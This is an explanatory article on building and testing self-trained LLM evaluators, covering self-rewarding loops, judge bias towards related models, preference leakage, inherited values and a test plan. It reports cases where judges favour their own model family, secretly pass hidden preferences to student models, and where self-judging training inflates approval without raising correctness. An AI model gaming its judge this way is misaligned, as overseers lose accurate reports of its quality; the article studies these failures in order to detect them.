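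A loop can also stall because the preferred and rejected answers become too similar. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed a Llama 3.1 8B model through four rounds of self-rewarding and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers it trained on. The score gap between the preferred and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size. These loops train with DPO, where each update depends on the difference between the gradients for the two answers. When the answers are nearly the same, the gradients nearly cancel and the model stops changing. A builder watching the loss or the weights might mistake this for successful convergence.

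Their solution uses the original model's answers as the rejected ones when they score lower than the current model's worst. For the preferred answers, they train a temporary next version of the model and use its output when it scores higher. Two rounds of this take about as much computing power as four ordinary rounds. They fine-tuned five starting models to answer and to judge, then applied both methods to each. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chatbot answers.

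| Starting model | Before the loop | Best round of plain self-rewarding | Best round of the temporal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 19.9 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0 | 35.6 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 21.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7 | 25.5 | 30.6 |

These results are direct evidence against the idea that repeated rounds make up for a weak starting model. The smallest Llama hardly improved, and the gap between it and the largest grew from 17 points to 32 under plain self-rewarding. The temporal method didn't close the gap either, and the researchers say this method would fail if plain self-rewarding brought no improvement at all. However, the scores measure how well the models answer, which a model's size limits in ways that better judging can't fix, so the gap in judging ability might be smaller.

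The quality of the judge also mattered. Both methods produced better models when a separate judge, AutoJ-13B, did the scoring instead of the 8-billion-parameter model itself. A 6-billion-parameter version of AutoJ did about as well as the model did when scoring itself.

### Judges that kept improving

Two projects from 2026 trained the judge itself over a longer period. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, worked with Qwen3 models that had already been through instruction and preference training. The judge gives eight verdicts on a pair, each counting as +1 or −1 depending on which answer it prefers. The training label is the sign of

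(average of the current verdicts) + (average of the labels the pair received earlier)

If the current verdicts average −0.2 and the earlier labels average +0.5, the sum is +0.3 and the label stays positive. If the sum is zero, the judge learns nothing from that pair this time. The judge gets a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the label and loses 1 for each that doesn't. It also gets a bonus of 0.1 when a matching verdict comes with an explanation that resembles its other explanations of the pair.

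| Training of the judge | Qwen3-4B, average of five benchmarks | Qwen3-8B, average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Majority vote of its own verdicts | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| *ConsistRM* | 71.0 | 73.5 |

The memory of earlier labels was the most important part. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 70.4, slightly less than before any training. Liang and colleagues also found that the labels' agreement with human ones rose from 80.3% to 91.5% over 320 training steps, so this loop moved towards an outside standard as well as towards agreement with itself.

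However, the researchers used human labels to help choose the training pairs. They removed every pair on which the untrained model matched the human label in all eight attempts, which left about 12,000 to 13,000 harder pairs. A builder without labels couldn't do this. The memory also makes the starting model's verdicts hard to overturn. By the formula, if a pair has one earlier label, even eight verdicts against it only bring the sum to zero, so the label can't reverse until the judge has seen the pair at least once more. This keeps a good judge from drifting, but it would also preserve a poor judge's first mistakes.

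*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) kept a loop improving for ten rounds, far longer than the other projects. A Challenger model writes difficult tasks, a Solver model learns to answer them, and a judge scores the answers. The judge trains on pairs of answers whose labels don't depend on its own scores. In half of the pairs, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the other half, an answer the models built by splitting the task into parts counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

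The researchers checked these labels with Claude Opus 4.8, ignoring ties. In the first round, its judgments matched 87.9% of the labels that favoured the Solver over the Challenger, but only 21.1% of those that favoured the divided task. The Solver couldn't yet solve the parts reliably, so dividing the task usually gave a worse answer. On average, the first round's labels were only slightly better than chance. By the later rounds, the match was about 66% for labels favouring the Solver and between 70% and 80% for those favouring the divided task.

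The judge's RM-Bench score still rose from 92.61 to 93.95, and from 85.08 to 89.85 on the hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style. It trained on only about 500 pairs per round, which probably limited the damage from the early labels. Training the judge also helped the Solver. With a frozen judge, the Solver's scores levelled off after about three rounds and finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones.

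*J-Zero* does not show that a poor judge can improve itself in this way. Its judge started as a Skywork reward model by Liu and colleagues, already trained on a large set of preference data that people had helped to check. The Solver's starting model also made a large difference. Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained, gained 10.3 points on the combined benchmarks, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.1. The Llama model had already been instruction-tuned, so it may have had fewer easy improvements left to make.

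### When to stop

Chu and colleagues stopped training when the average score on either checkable or open-ended tasks began to fall, and kept the last model before the drop. This rule catches a loss in one area that a gain in another would hide. However, they used the same benchmarks to choose the stopping point and to report the results, so the final scores are somewhat too favourable. A builder should use separate labels for stopping and for reporting.

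The rule also needs some allowance for chance. Because successive evaluators judge the same pairs, a builder can look only at the verdicts that changed. A new round is clearly better if

(wrong verdicts corrected) − (right verdicts spoiled) > 2 × √(all verdicts that changed between right and wrong)

Suppose a new evaluator, tested on 400 pairs, corrects 20 verdicts and spoils 12. The net gain of 8 pairs, or two percentage points, is below the threshold of about 11 pairs, so it could easily be luck. Confirming a smaller gain of 0.6 points, like the one in the fifth round of *Self-Taught Evaluators*, takes nearly 9,000 pairs if 8% of verdicts change. Few builders will have that many, so it is reasonable to stop after two rounds in a row without a clear gain and keep the earlier, simpler model. For most of the loops described here, that would mean stopping after three to five rounds.

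Some warning signs don't require labels:

- The judge gives most answers the top score, or nearly always prefers the answer in one position.
- The preferred and rejected answers in the training data become hard to tell apart.
- The judge agrees with its previous version more and more often, but its accuracy on the trusted labels doesn't rise.

None of these three figures should be a training target, because a loop can improve all of them without making the judge more accurate. High agreement between rounds is also no reason to stop if the labels come from outside the judge and accuracy is still rising.

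A builder can test the starting model's influence by running the loop for two or three rounds from two different starting models and comparing the resulting evaluators on the same pairs. If their verdicts and accuracy move closer together with each round, the starting model's influence is fading. If each evaluator becomes more self-consistent but the two still disagree as much as before, more rounds are unlikely to help, and the builder should change the starting model or find a better source of labels.

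## Testing the evaluator for inherited errors and preferences

Comparing evaluators built from two starting models can show that the starting model still matters, but not which evaluator is right. That requires labels that neither starting model produced. Suppose 10% of a pipeline's labels favour the worse answer. A builder who tested only on held-out pairs from the same pipeline would keep the wrong evaluator, because one that has learned to repeat those mistakes would score 100%, while one that judges every pair correctly would score 90%.

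Public benchmarks avoid most but not all of this problem. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet decide which answers were accurate, and people only spot-checked the results. An evaluator that learned from GPT-4o's judgments could make some of the same mistakes as the answer key. In the mathematics and safety parts, people checked every example.

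### How far the gain carries over

Besides RewardBench, Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2, whose labels come from people's ratings of each answer, and MT-Bench, whose labels come from people's choices between two answers, excluding ties. The last column of the table shows how much of the starting model's error was gone after five rounds.

| Test | Before training | After five rounds | Fall in wrong verdicts |
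|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average of the four categories | 76.1 | 88.3 | 51% |
| HelpSteer2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 16% |
| MT-Bench | 77.8 | 78.9 | 5% |

Training halved the errors on RewardBench but barely changed them on MT-Bench, possibly because MT-Bench had little room for improvement. People disagree about which answer is better, so no judge can match all of their choices. If a typical person sides with the majority on 80% of pairs, a judge that always sides with the majority scores 80%.

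The scores fit a limit of about that size. GPT-4 scored 79.1, and the evaluator reached only 79.5 with a majority vote over 32 judgments. If the limit were 80%, the rise from 77.8 to 78.9 would be half the possible improvement, much like the result on RewardBench. But Wang and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with each other, so the 80% limit is a guess. The evaluator's score also varied between 77.5 and 79.0 from round to round, so the whole gain could be noise.

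The MT-Bench average also combines gains and losses. Agreement with people rose from 73.8% to 81.8% on coding and by one to three points on mathematics, reasoning, science and the humanities. It fell from 78.8% to 75.2% on role-play and from 70.0% to 68.5% on writing, and a limit on the possible score can't explain those declines. The categories are small and their scores fluctuate between rounds, but the pattern resembles that of the J1 judges, which improved much more at recognizing correct answers than at predicting people's taste.

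HelpSteer2 gives better evidence that the evaluator came closer to human judgment, because the evaluator's score on it stayed above the starting level after every round. Together, the three tests support a modest gain in agreement with people and a much larger gain in recognizing the kinds of mistake that RewardBench contains.

Training did less for the evaluator's sensitivity to answer order. On RewardBench, the finished evaluator was 5.6 points more accurate when the better answer came second. On HelpSteer2 the two orders gave similar accuracy, 71.6% and 70.3%, but that doesn't mean the verdicts were stable. Wang and colleagues also counted how often the evaluator was right in both orders. A pair that it judges correctly in only one order adds half a point to the average accuracy and nothing to this stricter count, so

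share of pairs with a changed verdict = 2 × (average accuracy − accuracy in both orders)

For the finished evaluator this is 2 × (71.0 − 60.6), or about 21%. For the untrained Llama it is 2 × (65.5 − 56.5), or 18%. The finished evaluator was right in both orders more often, but its verdict also changed between orders slightly more often. Some of these changes come from random sampling rather than the order itself, because the evaluator ran at a temperature of 0.7 on this test.

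### Favouring the answers of related models

An evaluator may also favour answers by models related to its own starting model. Malik and colleagues tested for this in reward models that started from Tulu, Llama and Qwen. They collected eight models' answers to 977 prompts and had every reward model score them. Reward models use different scales, so the researchers converted each one's scores to rankings before comparing them.

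Reward models ranked the answers of their own starting model, or of its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did, and the difference was statistically significant. Separately, reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes answers by Tulu, also favoured Tulu's answers. But the bias towards the starting model remained when the researchers compared only reward models trained on the same data.

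A builder can easily measure this lean wrongly. The obvious method is to count how often a judge prefers its own family's answers, but a strong family deserves to win often. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge:

lift for a family = support from its own judge − average support from the other judges

The test covered four families of open models from 2024 and included 9,312 judgments. Each judge evaluated not its own answers but those of a smaller or larger model from its family.

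| Family of the answers | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

The Yi judge was as biased toward Yi's answers as the Qwen judge was toward Qwen's. It chose Yi's answers only about half the time, which looks fair, but the other judges chose them much less often.

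Awuni and colleagues also had people compare some of the same answers. Adjusting for the people's choices left the judges' preference for their own family's answers almost unchanged, so differences in answer quality don't explain it. Familiarity might explain it. On average, a judge gave each token in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference removed 61% of the statistical link between family and preference, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

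*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. The researchers had models judge selections instead of written text, which removed differences in writing style. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, they no longer favoured their own. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false. Tests should therefore hide the names of the models that wrote the answers.

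Better judging criteria may not stop judges from favouring their own answers. In a test on medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that seven of eight judges did so even when the prompt set out no criteria, so the wording of the criteria was not the cause.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a chatbot trained on data written by a model related to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this problem its name. The chatbot picks up habits of style and format from the data, and the judge rewards them.

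In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of a pretrained-only model on each set of answers. They then compared the resulting chatbots two at a time, using the two models that had written their data as judges. The leakage score measures how far each judge favours its own student:

leakage = average over the two students of (W − M) / M

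W is the student's win rate according to its own teacher, and M is the average of the win rates from both judges. If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 62% and the other judge gives that student 38%, M is 50% and the leakage is 24%.

Four of the six comparisons showed leakage of 16% to 28%. The two between students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost none (−0.1% and 1.7%), so leakage isn't inevitable. Elsewhere, it depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data. These figures are for students that started from Mistral 7B, with GPT and Gemini models writing the data and judging.

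| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the data | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it recognizes an answer is not a useful check. But a small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer with 82% accuracy. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini.

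Leakage should be smaller when a model supplies only preferences. Li and colleagues measured 5.2% leakage when they used each teacher's choices between two answers for DPO, and 23.6% when they trained on the teacher's own answers. An evaluator usually supplies choices, so the lower figure is the closer comparison. In the *Self-Taught Evaluators* pipeline, Mixtral also wrote both answers in each pair, so its general style didn't indicate which answer was labeled better. A pipeline that takes its better answers from one model and its worse ones from another could teach an evaluator to prefer the first model's style.

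Leakage can still mislead a builder who tests the evaluator by using it to train a chatbot. If a related model then judges the chatbot, a high score may only mean that the two share a style.

### Values from pretraining

An evaluator can inherit preferences about more than writing style. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "success", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". An earlier study compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference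 data. The one built on Llama ranked "Freedom" first, and the one built on Gemma ranked "Love" first.

The same difference appeared in the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models and in the pretrained models they were built from, so it must have begun before the reward models were trained on any preference data. All ten reward models ranked highly on RewardBench, so a good benchmark score doesn't rule out such a difference.

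To see whether training removes the inherited difference, Christian and colleagues trained small Llama and Gemma models on the same preference pairs. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the models narrowed only during the first third of training. With another dataset, about 100,000 pairs removed most of that gap, but a gap between Qwen and the other two families remained. Other researchers' reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserved more of the starting model.

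*Self-Taught Evaluators* used at most about 20,000 judgments, mostly about whether an answer fits the instruction. Training on these seems unlikely to change many of the starting model's values, although nobody has tested the evaluator for this. Inherited values could matter when someone asks whether to accept a promotion in a distant city, since one sensible answer might stress the career and another the family left behind. But one-word answers are limited evidence of how a judge compares full paragraphs, especially when it writes out its reasons first.

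### When the evaluator trains another model

Malik and colleagues found a disadvantage to choosing an evaluator unrelated to the model it will train, though that might seem the safest choice. They trained the instruction-tuned Tulu 3 8B by reinforcement learning with each of 17 reward models, and compared the results with a simpler use in which each reward model picked the best of 16 finished answers. The table leaves out three reward models that they deliberately trained on reversed labels.

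| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Average when picking the best of 16 | Average after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that started from Tulu | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two that started from Tulu but trained on preferences for different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

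Tulu scored 54.1 on these tasks before reinforcement learning. The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among finished answers, yet they hardly improved Tulu. A Tulu-based reward model with a RewardBench 2 score of only 49.8 raised Tulu's score to 60.2. Changing how closely training held Tulu to its starting behaviour did not remove the difference.

Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama, so sharing a pretrained model wasn't enough. However, Llama Instruct was the only mismatched starting point in the experiment. The researchers also used only reward models that split text into tokens the same way Tulu does, so they did not test a completely unrelated family.

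Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a possible explanation. They prove that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers that the trained model is likely to write. The minimum time for a given improvement grows in proportion to

(variance of the scores)^(−1/3)

Suppose two reward models rank three likely answers correctly, but one scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 and the other 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They are equally accurate, but the second set of scores has 1,600 times the variance. All else equal, the minimum training time is about 12 times as long with the first reward model. The same reward model can score one model's likely answers far apart and another's close together, which would make it good for training only one of them. Malik and colleagues didn't measure this variance in their runs, so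 the idea that it caused their result remains a guess.

A judge may pass hidden preferences to a model that shares its starting weights. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge a hidden preference for an animal and had it score lists of invented syllables or numbers written by a small model that had started from the same weights. The scores affected the small model, but it never saw the judge's words. In 17 of the 46 setups that the researchers could analyse, the small model's own preference moved towards the judge's animal. The shifts were tiny, but undesirable traits such as rudeness could transfer the same way. The researchers detected no transfer with judges from another model family.

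Reading the training data wouldn't necessarily reveal such a trait. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that a model can pick up a preference from accurate paraphrases of unrelated text. It is less clear how general these effects are. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the original finding to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

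An evaluator that shares a lineage with another model may train that model more effectively, but it may also favour the model's answers and pass on traits that are hard to see. A builder can use a related evaluator for training as long as people and an unrelated judge test the result.

### Approval without accuracy

Even an unrelated judge may not be enough. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school math problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on its verdicts. The judge's approval rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, but a separate check against the correct answers, which was not used for judging or training, found that the share of correct answers stayed at about 0.20. When the model instead trained on whether its answers were correct, the judge's approval rate did not become inflated.

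In one run, the judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 91% after. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the wrong answers than before. Even a panel that required unanimous agreement from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Agreement between unrelated judges is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than it looks, because they can accept the same wrong answers.

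Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without written reasoning. The difference between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so this failure is more limited when a model is usually right. With written reasoning, the model was right 84% of the time and the difference was only about nine points. Zhou also trained a model to answer questions, not an evaluator on constructed pairs, so the experiment is most relevant to what may happen after an evaluator passes its tests and another model trains on its verdicts.

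When the judge had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the one under review, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. When it was told to recompute the answer but didn't have to commit first, it still accepted 72%. Committing first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. On coding tasks, it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse but improved all the larger ones.

### A test plan

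When an evaluator fails a test, the builder can tell whether the fault came from the starting models only by running the same test on them. The finished evaluator, its untrained version and the model that wrote the first training judgments should all judge the same pairs with the same prompt. If the untrained version has the same fault, the evaluator probably inherited it. If only the model that wrote the first judgments has it, the evaluator probably learned it from those judgments. If neither has it, the builder should look at the constructed pairs and the training itself.

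**Swapped orders.** As in the pilot test, each model should judge every pair in both orders. The builder should also record the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. A judge that chose at random would change its verdict on half of the pairs, so a higher share means it is following the position. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the share averaged 55.4%, and Gemma's was 78.8%. Averaging the two orders cancels a simple lean towards one position, but it can't show which item in a pair is better if the model never judged their quality.

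**Human labels from the target use.** People who know the intended use should choose between answers to real requests, with two people judging each pair. Their agreement rate roughly indicates the highest score the evaluator could reach. Two researchers who labelled 400 pairs for Awuni and colleagues, with ties allowed, gave the same verdict on only 66.5%. The builder should look mainly at pairs on which people agree, and include some in which both answers are correct but reflect different values. If the evaluator spots factual mistakes but regularly disagrees with people on the pairs that differ in values, it probably inherited a different standard from its starting weights. The builder should then add human choices to the training data or try another model family. Overall accuracy is not enough to check for this, because *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that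 two judges with the same score can have different biases.

**Outputs of unrelated models.** Some pairs should set an answer from a related model against one from an unrelated model. Li and colleagues use human labels to compare the evaluator's two kinds of mistake:

bias = (error rate when the unrelated answer is better) − (error rate when the related answer is better)

Suppose people prefer the unrelated model's answer in 200 pairs and the related model's answer in another 200. If the evaluator gets 60 of the first group wrong and 36 of the second, the bias is 30% − 18%, or 12 percentage points. With groups of this size, a bias of more than about nine points is unlikely to be due to chance. The builder should run the test separately for relatives of the starting weights and relatives of the model that wrote the data, to learn which of the two to replace. Developers often don't disclose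 what their models learned from, so using several supposedly unrelated models is safer than using one.

One test uses a hidden set of right and wrong answers to questions with known solutions, including wrong answers that the starting model itself gives. This set must stay separate from the labels used for training and model selection. If the wrong answers the evaluator accepts are mainly ones its starting model gives, it probably lacks the knowledge to catch them, and a more capable starting model should help more than extra rounds of training. If the starting model can solve the questions but still accepts wrong answers, the builder should first try having it commit to its own answer before judging others.

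The builder should repeat this last test whenever another model trains on the evaluator's verdicts, using that model's newest answers. If the evaluator's approval rises but the share of correct answers doesn't, the builder should stop training, even if the evaluator passed every earlier test.
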